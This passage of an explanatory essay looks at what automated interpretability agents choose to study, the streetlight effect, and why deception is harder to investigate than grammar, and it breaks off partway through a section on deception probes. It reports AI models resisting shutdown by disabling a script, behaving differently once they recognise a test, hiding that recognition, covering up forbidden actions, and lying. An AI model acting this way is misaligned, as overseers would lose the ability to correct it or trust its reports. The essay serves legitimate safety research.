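# What automated interpretability agents choose to study, and what they miss

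## What interpretability agents do and what the streetlight effect is

An interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to plan and run experiments on another model, called the target model, in order to explain it. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. For most of the field's history, people ran the experiments by hand, but agents took over part of that work from about 2023. They can form a hypothesis, test it, revise it and write up the result with little supervision.

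A large model does far more than any agent has time to examine, so someone or something has to choose what to study. A poor choice is hard to notice afterwards because the resulting report can still be accurate. For example, readers of an accurate report on how a model represents Spanish may still not know whether the model deceives its users. A common mistake is to study whatever is easiest to study, which researchers in many fields call the streetlight effect.

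### From a question to a written finding

*AI agents help explain other AI systems*, MIT CSAIL's account of work from 2023, describes the simplest kind of run. The agent studies a synthetic neuron, a small function that researchers wrote to imitate one unit of a language model. It cannot see inside the neuron, so it sends in words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car". It notices a stronger response to "car", tries planes and boats, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transportation and not to air or sea travel. The researchers then compare this with the correct answer, "ground transportation", which they know because they built the neuron. Agents of that generation failed to describe almost half of the test functions accurately. They did much better when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start with, an early hint that an agent's starting point affects what it finds.

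That agent had only black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change what happens inside the model. They read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A single neuron's activations are often hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to one concept, such as "written in French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the stricter condition that changing the feature should also change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

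A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent the target model's activations as a few active features from a long list. On a French sentence about cooking, a feature for French and another for food might be active, while thousands of others are inactive. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

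A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers attributed this ability to a circuit of 18 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system that starts from a request in ordinary words. In the paper's example, a user asks for features related to Spanish. The system runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the target model and records how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature activates on each prompt. A statistical routine then finds the features that are more active on the Spanish prompts and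 ranks them by how strong and how specific the difference is.

A language model then takes the top-ranked feature and a draft label. It writes a dozen texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and a dozen closely matched texts that should not. It measures the activations, scores the label on seven metrics and revises it where the label scored lowest. After a few rounds, its written finding is that the feature activates on "Spanish verb forms expressing desire", a restriction missing from the draft label.

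The system can also intervene on features. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a different Spanish feature, the model's completion of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael from the University of Iowa to Carlos, on the way to study in Costa Rica.

Explaining a feature this way with a small, cheap language model took thirteen model calls and about three minutes, and cost less than a cent. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando regard knowing where to look for features worth explaining as a central bottleneck.

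### Three choices

Every such run involves choosing which behaviour to study, where in the model to look, and which test to run. Different parties can make these choices. In the Spanish example, the user chose the behaviour, the statistical routine selected the location, and the language model chose the tests. InterpAgent's instructions forbid its supervising model from inventing its own tasks.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave their agent even less say over what it studied. People supplied both the task and the list of components in the circuit, and the agent had to work out what each component did. It had a good deal of autonomy, but only over its tests. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and proposed new experiments. It could check which words an attention head attends to, translate the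 model's intermediate states into the words they point towards, or replace a component's activation with one from a different prompt and see whether the answer changed. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component.

For practical work, Barez and colleagues propose that people define the scope, automated methods extract candidate features and circuits and rank them by importance, and people review the ranking. The results then depend heavily on how the methods measure importance. InterpAgent ranks features higher when they cleanly separate groups of prompts, but its score does not account for how much harm overlooking a feature would cause.

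### What the streetlight effect is

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man search for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) applies the idea to scientists, who tend to study what is easy to study. In economics, *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly narrower version, in which searchers crowd into areas where data are already available and neglect what theory or policy would recommend.

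An interpretability agent shows the streetlight effect when it favours research targets that are easy to study more than their importance justifies. A research target is the behaviour, feature or component that the agent decides to investigate. A target is tractable if the available tools are likely to produce a result with little effort, and legible if the result is easy to put into words and check against examples. Spanish, for example, is both tractable and legible. The term covers only an excessive preference for easy targets, because ease deserves some weight and starting with easy targets can be rational.

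The streetlight effect is a bias in which behaviours an agent studies or where in the model it looks. An agent free to choose its topic might spend its whole budget on languages and never examine deception. An agent told to study deception might look only at features whose existing labels mention lying.

Explaining a well-chosen target wrongly is a different fault from choosing the wrong target. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, one feature had a draft label about knowledge and understanding of technology, but it responded mainly to informal French. Haklay and colleagues re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. Over 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Choosing tests lazily is also a fault of this kind,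 because it harms the explanation without changing the target. Better tests can correct such mistakes, but they don't help when an agent has perfectly explained the wrong target.

### A measured precedent: the ignored genes

Human scientists have the same problem, and it has been measured in genetics. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked why a minority of human genes receives most of the research. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological traits for each of 12,948 genes, including its length and the abundance of its products in various tissues. They then trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes to predict the number of publications about each of the remaining 10%.

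The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation. Fifteen of the traits alone gave a correlation of 0.61. Scientists already suspected that each of these fifteen made a gene easier or harder to study by traditional methods. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87.

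Some of the fifteen traits, such as how well people tolerate mutations in the gene, plausibly reflect importance too, so predictability alone does not establish a bias. Separate signs of importance provide better evidence. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as others to be sensitive to damaging mutations or linked to a human trait in genome-wide surveys, while the gap in attention between the most and least studied genes was 13-fold. These ratios measure different things and nobody has settled what a fair ratio would be, but the most-studied genes do seem to have received much more attention than their importance warrants.

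Funding shows the same pattern. A model of the same kind predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases alone gave a correlation of 0.43, and adding them to the model raised its correlation only to 0.73. Scientists find more disease links for genes they study more, so even the 0.43 probably overstates the role of disease.

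Researchers also seem to keep studying familiar genes out of habit, even when other genes are no longer hard to study. The 16% of genes that were in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of publications in 2015. About 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, although 83% of these already had data from which an experiment could start.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence of the streetlight effect has to show that agents choose easier targets over harder ones that are equally important. A tally of what agents study is not enough, because a log may be full of language features only because users asked about languages, and an easy target may also be an important one. An experimenter could offer an agent pairs of targets that safety researchers rate as equally important, make one target in each pair easier to investigate, and count how often the agent chooses it.

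Hoelzemann and colleagues came close to this design with people. They first show, in a simple model, that perfectly rational searchers can get stuck. Several searchers choose among projects of low, medium or high value ($L$, $M$ or $H$, with probabilities $p_L$, $p_M$ and $p_H$) over two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first round before the second. Suppose that one medium project is already public knowledge. Everyone settles for it if

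$$M - (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H - M).$$

The left side is what a searcher loses now by trying an unknown project, and the right side is what they can expect to gain in the next round.

In an invented example, each project is worth 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If an early result reveals a project worth 5, a searcher who tries an unknown project instead loses 2.5 on average in the first round and gains 0.5 on average in the second. Nobody tries one, and each searcher collects 10 over the two rounds. Without the early result, ten searchers facing ten unknown projects would spread out, have a 65% chance of finding a project worth 10, and average about 10.7 each, so the early result leaves everyone slightly worse off on average.

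The researchers then ran the game with human players. Revealing a medium project cut the chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. The experimenters decided what to reveal, so the difference could not have come from the players' own sense of what mattered.

The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from genetics research. Human genes that mice share are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to explore them earlier, and whether they are the valuable genes for a given disease is close to chance. Diseases with a promising but second-rate gene on record before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than diseases whose early candidates had all looked poor. An analysis that used only the chance differences between mice and humans confirmed the pattern. These results demonstrate a mechanism and a method of measurement, but they concern groups of people who could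 benefit from one another's discoveries. How strongly the mechanism or the method carries over to a single AI agent is an open question.

### Three possible causes

Suppose an agent does keep returning to easy targets. The cause may lie with its designer, its tools or the agent itself.

The designer sets the agent's task and decides what counts as success. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used language families as their main benchmark because they wanted a "simple and verifiable test case". That is a sensible way to validate a new system but a poor guide to what it should study later. The system also found features for code, mathematics and harmful prompts, so it was not limited to language. If the narrow focus comes from the designer, the remedy is to change the task or the measure of success.

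Tools also limit what agents study, though less visibly. InterpAgent's search needs prompts with group labels. Anyone can label a text as Spanish, but nobody can label examples of a behaviour that hasn't been noticed yet. Telling an agent to concentrate on deception will achieve little if it has no labelled examples of deception. It needs new data or new tools.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that the language models at the centre of these agents generally write less informative test cases for abstract or context-dependent features. An agent free to choose its targets might drift towards concrete features, where its experiments give clear results. Their study could not show whether this happens, because their agent worked to a user's request. A designer who found such a drift could change the model, tell it explicitly what to prioritise, or have a person choose the targets.

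Research on neglected genes shows why we should find the cause of neglect before trying to fix it. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines where these genes drop out of research. Experiments might fail to detect them, the scientists who detect them might not highlight them, or later scientists might not follow them up. In 148 studies that measured gene activity across the genome, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment. As a group, these genes had previously received about as much attention as human genes in general. The studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, which were far better known than the rest, and later papers mostly repeated this selection.

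The instruments had worked, and the loss came when people decided what to write about, so buying more sensitive equipment would not have prevented it. Anyone who runs an interpretability agent can make the same check if the logs keep every candidate the tools found, not just the few the agent investigated.

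## What interpretability has studied so far

An interpretability agent's language model learned from human researchers' papers, its designers test it on tasks from those papers, and its tools are often the ones people built for the same work. If researchers have tended to study easy targets, an agent can do the same even if it has no preference of its own.

In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues describe how many researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to check whether a network's activations contained grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence, or the sentence's length. Later researchers studied small networks that add numbers, a grammatical puzzle that is now one of the field's standard examples, and induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text.

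### Indirect object identification

The puzzle uses the earlier sentence about Mary and John going to the store. John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name that person. The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained much of how GPT-2 small does this. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those heads into seven groups. The 18-head version that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent has six groups.

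The main part of the circuit works in three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. Finally, name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, took the signal that one head sent directly to the output, and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. They counted the head as important if the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, and so on back through the model. They also tested what each group did. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a name, that name was among the head's five strongest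 outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues chose the task because it means something linguistically and because a person can write down a simple procedure that solves it. Several other properties make it convenient:

- The answer is a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, so one prediction settles whether the model succeeded.
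- The sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Changing only the names removes the information needed for the answer and keeps the grammar.
- GPT-2 small is an open model with only 12 layers of 12 heads, so researchers can test every head in turn.
- The model is good at the task. Across 100,000 sentences it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

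These conveniences also limit what the explanation covers. The 99.3% figure is for a choice between two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it predicts a name at all.

Even within those limits, the explanation is incomplete. Some backup heads take over the copying only when researchers disable the usual name movers, and other heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues did not explain the model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Yet when they disabled all of these layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit also failed their most demanding tests. This task was chosen partly for its simplicity, so nobody should expect an agent to fully explain a harder behaviour.

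### The same tasks in later benchmarks

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list "streetlight interpretability" among the weaknesses of current methods. They observe that researchers deliberately chose tasks that were easy to define and study, and that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well. The published successes therefore make the methods look more dependable than they are. A model that learned about interpretability from those successes could easily overestimate how well the methods would work on behaviours that weren't chosen for being easy to study.

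Benchmarks can keep a field on familiar tasks because researchers want results they can compare with earlier ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods that locate circuits and concepts inside models. They regard any benchmark as a claim about what matters to a field. They chose IOI and simple arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively, and added two kinds of multiple-choice question because these had received less study. They warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that hold only for those tasks.

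One of the newer tasks is barely harder than IOI. The model is given the statement that a box is brown and has to pick the box's colour from four options. The other task uses grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which developers also use to test ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues were the first to investigate performance on ARC by intervening inside models.

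The choice of target model restricts the choice of task, because researchers usually cannot learn much about how a model does a task it cannot do. GPT-2 small, the field's most familiar small model, answers 92% of the benchmark's IOI items correctly but no more than 10% of the items in any other task. Researchers who study only GPT-2 small, and agents whose tools support only models like it, therefore have little choice but to study the field's familiar tasks too.

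The way researchers score circuits also favours tasks like IOI. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. Suppose the gap is 4 in the whole model, 3 with only the circuit working and 0 with everything disabled. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 0.75.

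To calculate this score, a researcher needs a correct answer, a competing answer and a matched prompt that would make the competing answer correct. In IOI, changing the names provides all three. When a model gradually misleads a user over a long conversation, no single token is misleading, so a researcher would first have to build a simplified version of the behaviour.

Newer evaluations reuse the same tasks and add new ones. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), on how to evaluate interpretability research, includes replications of work on IOI, acronyms, comparing years, naming the arguments of Python functions, and modular addition. It also includes open-ended questions about sarcasm, misspelled words, why a model struggles to write a specified number of words, and how it distinguishes moral wrongness from bad outcomes. Evaluators can check the replications against published results, but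 they need another way to judge answers to the open-ended questions.

### Testing an agent on published circuits

Haklay and colleagues show that using published results as the answer key can cause problems. They collected six circuit analyses from the literature. Two covered IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four covered comparing years, completing acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and tracking which item is in which box. Most of the models were small, and only the box task used one with billions of parameters, LLaMA-7B.

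The researchers gave the agent each task and its circuit, along with 20 prompts. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, explained each component, and Claude then grouped components with similar roles. OpenAI's GPT-5, the judge, matched each explanation to one of the human explanations for that circuit.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, with no further experiments. Both this "one-shot" system and the agent came fairly close to the human explanations but did not consistently match them, and the agent did no better on average. The agent's 6,382 tool calls did not consistently improve its scores.

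The agent's experiments may still have been useful. It tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot system could not do. For example, it used a sentence about a company and a client instead of two people to see whether a head responded to grammatical roles or to the idea of giving. But the judge saw only the final explanations, so careful testing improved the agent's result only if it brought the wording closer to the published account.

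Claude may also have memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked it to describe the IOI circuit without running experiments, it listed individual heads by layer and number and gave the published role of each group. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For the box task, Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published findings, but it guessed a procedure much like the reported one.

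A reader of the agent's working notes would probably not have noticed that Claude recognised the IOI task. Claude did not mention it, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary, although one from the one-shot system used the phrase "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could recite. So unfamiliar wording and an imperfect score are not good evidence that an agent worked something out for itself.

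To separate recall from the use of evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before the model saw them. They scrambled each set of results and mixed the scrambled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled result}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is given the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ only scrambled ones. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. A model that relied only on memory would do about equally well at every level of noise, so memory alone cannot explain their performance.

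Below that level, their accuracy hardly changed. The true pattern may still have been visible through the noise, or the model may have used memory to fill in what the noise hid. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers ran it only on IOI. It is still a useful check on an agent's report, because if the agent reaches the same conclusion from scrambled data, its experiments did not support that conclusion.

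### Why replication tests reward known ground

A replication test requires a published answer, so it includes only tasks that people found worth studying and managed to explain. A developer who improves an agent against such a test improves it on tasks selected this way. In Haklay and colleagues' version, the agent doesn't choose its target, so its score doesn't measure whether it would choose well.

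The test can also penalise a correct discovery. The agent had good reason, based on the data, to dispute the old description of an attention head as a "previous-token" head, but a judge that compares answers with the published account marks this as a failure. Such a judge also accepts informed guesses. Haklay and colleagues point out that few circuits have published explanations, so a model that knows the field has only a small set of likely answers to choose from.

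This shows only that replication tests would not discourage agents from preferring familiar targets, not that agents trained or selected on those tests will have that preference when they are later free to choose.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measure the distance between two heads as

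$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) expresses how much the predictions change after an exchange. The $KQ$ weights determine where a head attends, and the $OV$ weights determine what information it passes on. A good explanation should put heads that are close together into the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, the one-shot system's averaged −0.08 and random groupings averaged −0.28.

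On that task, groupings with higher scores tended to match the human grouping more closely (correlation 0.74). For IOI in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03, so the score is not yet reliable. If it becomes reliable, evaluators could test agents on circuits that nobody has explained, which would remove one reason for returning to IOI. Someone would still have to choose the behaviour and locate the circuit, and the score does not measure whether the behaviour was worth explaining.

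### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about whether the field's focus on small, tidy problems was a mistake. Defenders argue that methods have to be developed on simple problems first. Wang and colleagues presented their circuit as evidence that people can understand large models mechanistically, and as a step towards bigger models and more complex tasks. The answer depends largely on whether methods that work on easy problems also work on hard ones.

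Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that people studied induction heads because they were easy to study, and that it is unclear how explaining the IOI circuit would help anyone detect deception. The essay also questions the plan of listing every feature in a model and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as hacking, are high-level and may not appear in any single feature. Segerie expects that a laboratory that discovered deception in a model would probably do so by ordinary prompting.

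In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more broadly that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent." Much of the work used small models, and they doubt that it scales. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons before individual parts. They also suspect that the search for a complete mechanism appeals to researchers who like neat explanations. If they are right, researchers have chosen what to study partly because they enjoy it, as well as because they find it easy.

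Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepted part of this criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed to do it. In hindsight, the team learned little from better scores about whether the method was useful, and learned more by testing it on practical problems. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false.

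The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem whose solution would be real progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. It also requires stronger justification for studying very small models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not occur in the most advanced systems. Nanda and colleagues add that most existing techniques work poorly on today's important behaviours, which involve large models, long chains of written reasoning and agents that act in complex environments.

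Two of their examples point in different directions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied. They needed no white-box tools, much as Segerie would have predicted.

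In the other case, Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers then used a fairly simple white-box method to weaken this recognition, subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

Later work also counts against the strongest version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the system helped them find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. They supported these findings with independent methods. Interpretability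 has therefore contributed to real safety work, but these contributions did not depend on a complete account of any circuit, so they do little to justify the earlier focus on small circuits.

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn goes too far. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to keep working that way, but they reply that researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because it appeals to them. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of exploration is producing anything.

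*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more technical reason for ambition. It argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary, fixable problems. If this working hypothesis is right, agents could easily study many more behaviours directly, though they would still have to decide where to begin.

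Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a move away from the team's long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable parts, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two main reasons. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems. Models have also taken harmful actions that need explaining, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

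Two leading laboratories now put more weight on safety-relevant targets than most of the older literature does, and a model trained mainly on that literature may not reflect the change. Claude Opus 4.1, which Haklay and colleagues used in their agent, came out before either laboratory announced the change. Anyone who wants an agent to follow current priorities should state them in its instructions.

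### Building a coverage table

Nobody seems to have published a count of interpretability papers by the behaviour they study. Such a count would require someone to read and classify each paper, and even counting the papers is difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey that tracks the field's growth, found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" returned papers unrelated to AI, while adding "neural networks" excluded relevant ones.

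A coverage table is a cheaper substitute. Each row is a behaviour, and the columns record how deep the best evidence goes and what is still missing. Four levels of depth are enough for a start:

- **Observed:** the behaviour appears in the model's outputs.
- **Read:** researchers have found a sign of it in the model's activations.
- **Changed:** an intervention on the model's internals alters the behaviour.
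- **Traced:** researchers have identified the components involved and tested what they do.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers can influence refusal and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) by shifting activations in a particular direction. It also reports that the effects depend heavily on the prompts, the layer and the strength of the shift.

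| Behaviour | Model | Deepest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Traced to 26 heads by Wang and colleagues | An account of the MLP layers; the circuit fails the hardest tests |
| Tracking which item is in which box | LLaMA-7B | Traced to 64 heads | Haklay and colleagues found heads that do not consistently fit their description |
| Grade-school science questions | Llama-3.1 8B and others | Changed by Mueller and colleagues | A full account of what each component does |
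| Refusal and sycophancy | Various | Changed, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* | Reliable effects across prompts and models |
| Recognising a test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Changed, as Nanda and colleagues describe | A complete remedy; the intervention only partly removed the problem |
| Recognising a test without saying so | Claude Opus 4.6 | Read by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A guarantee that the translations are accurate, since training does not directly reward accuracy |
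| Resisting shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Observed, and removed with a clearer prompt by Nanda and colleagues | Any evidence from inside the model |

In these examples, the deepest evidence is about language puzzles in older models. The evidence on safety-relevant behaviour is shallower but comes from much more capable models. Seven hand-picked examples cannot show how the whole field divides its effort. Deeper evidence is also not always necessary. For example, a clearer prompt explained Gemini's behaviour well enough for the researchers to stop there.

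If the table's rows come from published papers, it will leave out every behaviour that nobody has studied and reproduce the bias it was meant to reveal. It is better to start with rows for the behaviours that would do the most harm if they went unnoticed, then search for evidence and keep the rows where none is found. Deception should be one of these rows, although deciding what counts as evidence takes more work for deception than for a grammatical task.

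The same table can hold an agent's results. After each run, the operator records which row the run addressed and whether it deepened the evidence. If fifty runs have all added detail to the first two rows, the operator can see this without reading fifty reports.

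## Why deception is harder to study than grammar

A row for deception in a coverage table will probably be slow to fill, even if the agent has no bias towards easy targets. To get a trustworthy result from an experiment, researchers need a definition of the behaviour, examples with reliable labels, matched controls that differ only in the behaviour, a trigger that produces the behaviour on demand, and a way to check the answer. The two targets below differ on almost all of these.

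| Requirement | A feature for Spanish text | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Text written in Spanish | A systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something |
| Labelled examples | Any Spanish speaker can label them | The label depends on what the model believes and intends |
| Matched controls | The same sentences in another language | The same false statements, made with no intent to deceive |
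| Trigger | Spanish text | Prompts that produce false statements, perhaps through role-play or obedience |
| Check | New texts, and amplifying the feature to see if the output turns Spanish | New examples, which need reliable labels too |

Ordinary text supplies everything the Spanish study needs. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected single neurons by eye and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation. Deception also has a workable definition, but examples of it are harder to label correctly. This also makes the controls and the final check harder, because both need correctly labelled examples.

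### Error, role-play or lie

The definition in the table comes from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). It excludes honest mistakes, but it refers to a belief and a purpose, neither of which is visible in the text a model produces.

Researchers define lying differently, so an agent that collects examples from several datasets may mix labels that mean different things. For example, a model prompted to be a conspiracy theorist may write that the government faked the Moon landing. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie because the same model, in its usual assistant role, says the landing was real. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false at that moment, so their answer depends on whether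 the prompt changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues would also want to know whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

A model can make false statements without trying to deceive anyone. Researchers once trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. It probably learned to respond to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may whine because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. An experimenter can run a similar test on a model by changing what it has reason to think about its listener, but then each label requires a small investigation.

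Role-play causes more confusion because it is the easiest way to get a model to say false things. MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, which MASK's rules label dishonest. But Gemini surrounded the assurance with narration such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have encouraged that suspicion, but Gemini wrote the narration without being asked it.

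A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answers were honest.

The labels also contain plain errors. One part of *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and dishonest model answers, contains questions about hazardous science that a model answered correctly in harmless contexts and incorrectly when the user seemed dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one target model's responses. The checker disagreed with the key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker also makes mistakes, but spot checks by hand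 suggested that about a third of the original questions had faulty keys, which can cause a correct answer to be labelled a lie.

### Finding out what a model believes

Asking the model does not settle the matter, because a lying model may lie again and an honest one may describe itself wrongly. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model researchers often use in this work, 22 questions about hidden aims and training. It had no hidden objective, but it falsely confessed on four questions, including one that asked directly whether it had such an objective.

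Observers can usually guess an animal's motive, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models, researchers are unsure of both the motives and the beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, a model also only produces text, so the only evidence against one statement is often another statement. They suggest that models which act, such as coding agents, may be better subjects, because their actions can contradict what they tell people.

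A model's written reasoning is good evidence of deception when it states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to spot the stated intention, and nobody would know how well it works on a model that doesn't write its plan down.

Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence beginning "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model revealed this belief by using "allée", the feminine form of "gone". Models trained this way from Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of unfamiliar situations where gender was relevant. Such behavior is much better evidence than a confession, but it exists only for beliefs that leave some detectable sign. A test set of verified lies will therefore leave out any that a model hides completely.

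### Probes for deception

Researchers have built many deception detectors despite these problems, and most are probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best known in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then insert the same statement of fact as its reply, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They record the activations at each token except the last five, so the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. A linear classifier then learns to predict which instruction the model received.

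To score a new answer of $n$ tokens, the researchers average the probe's output:

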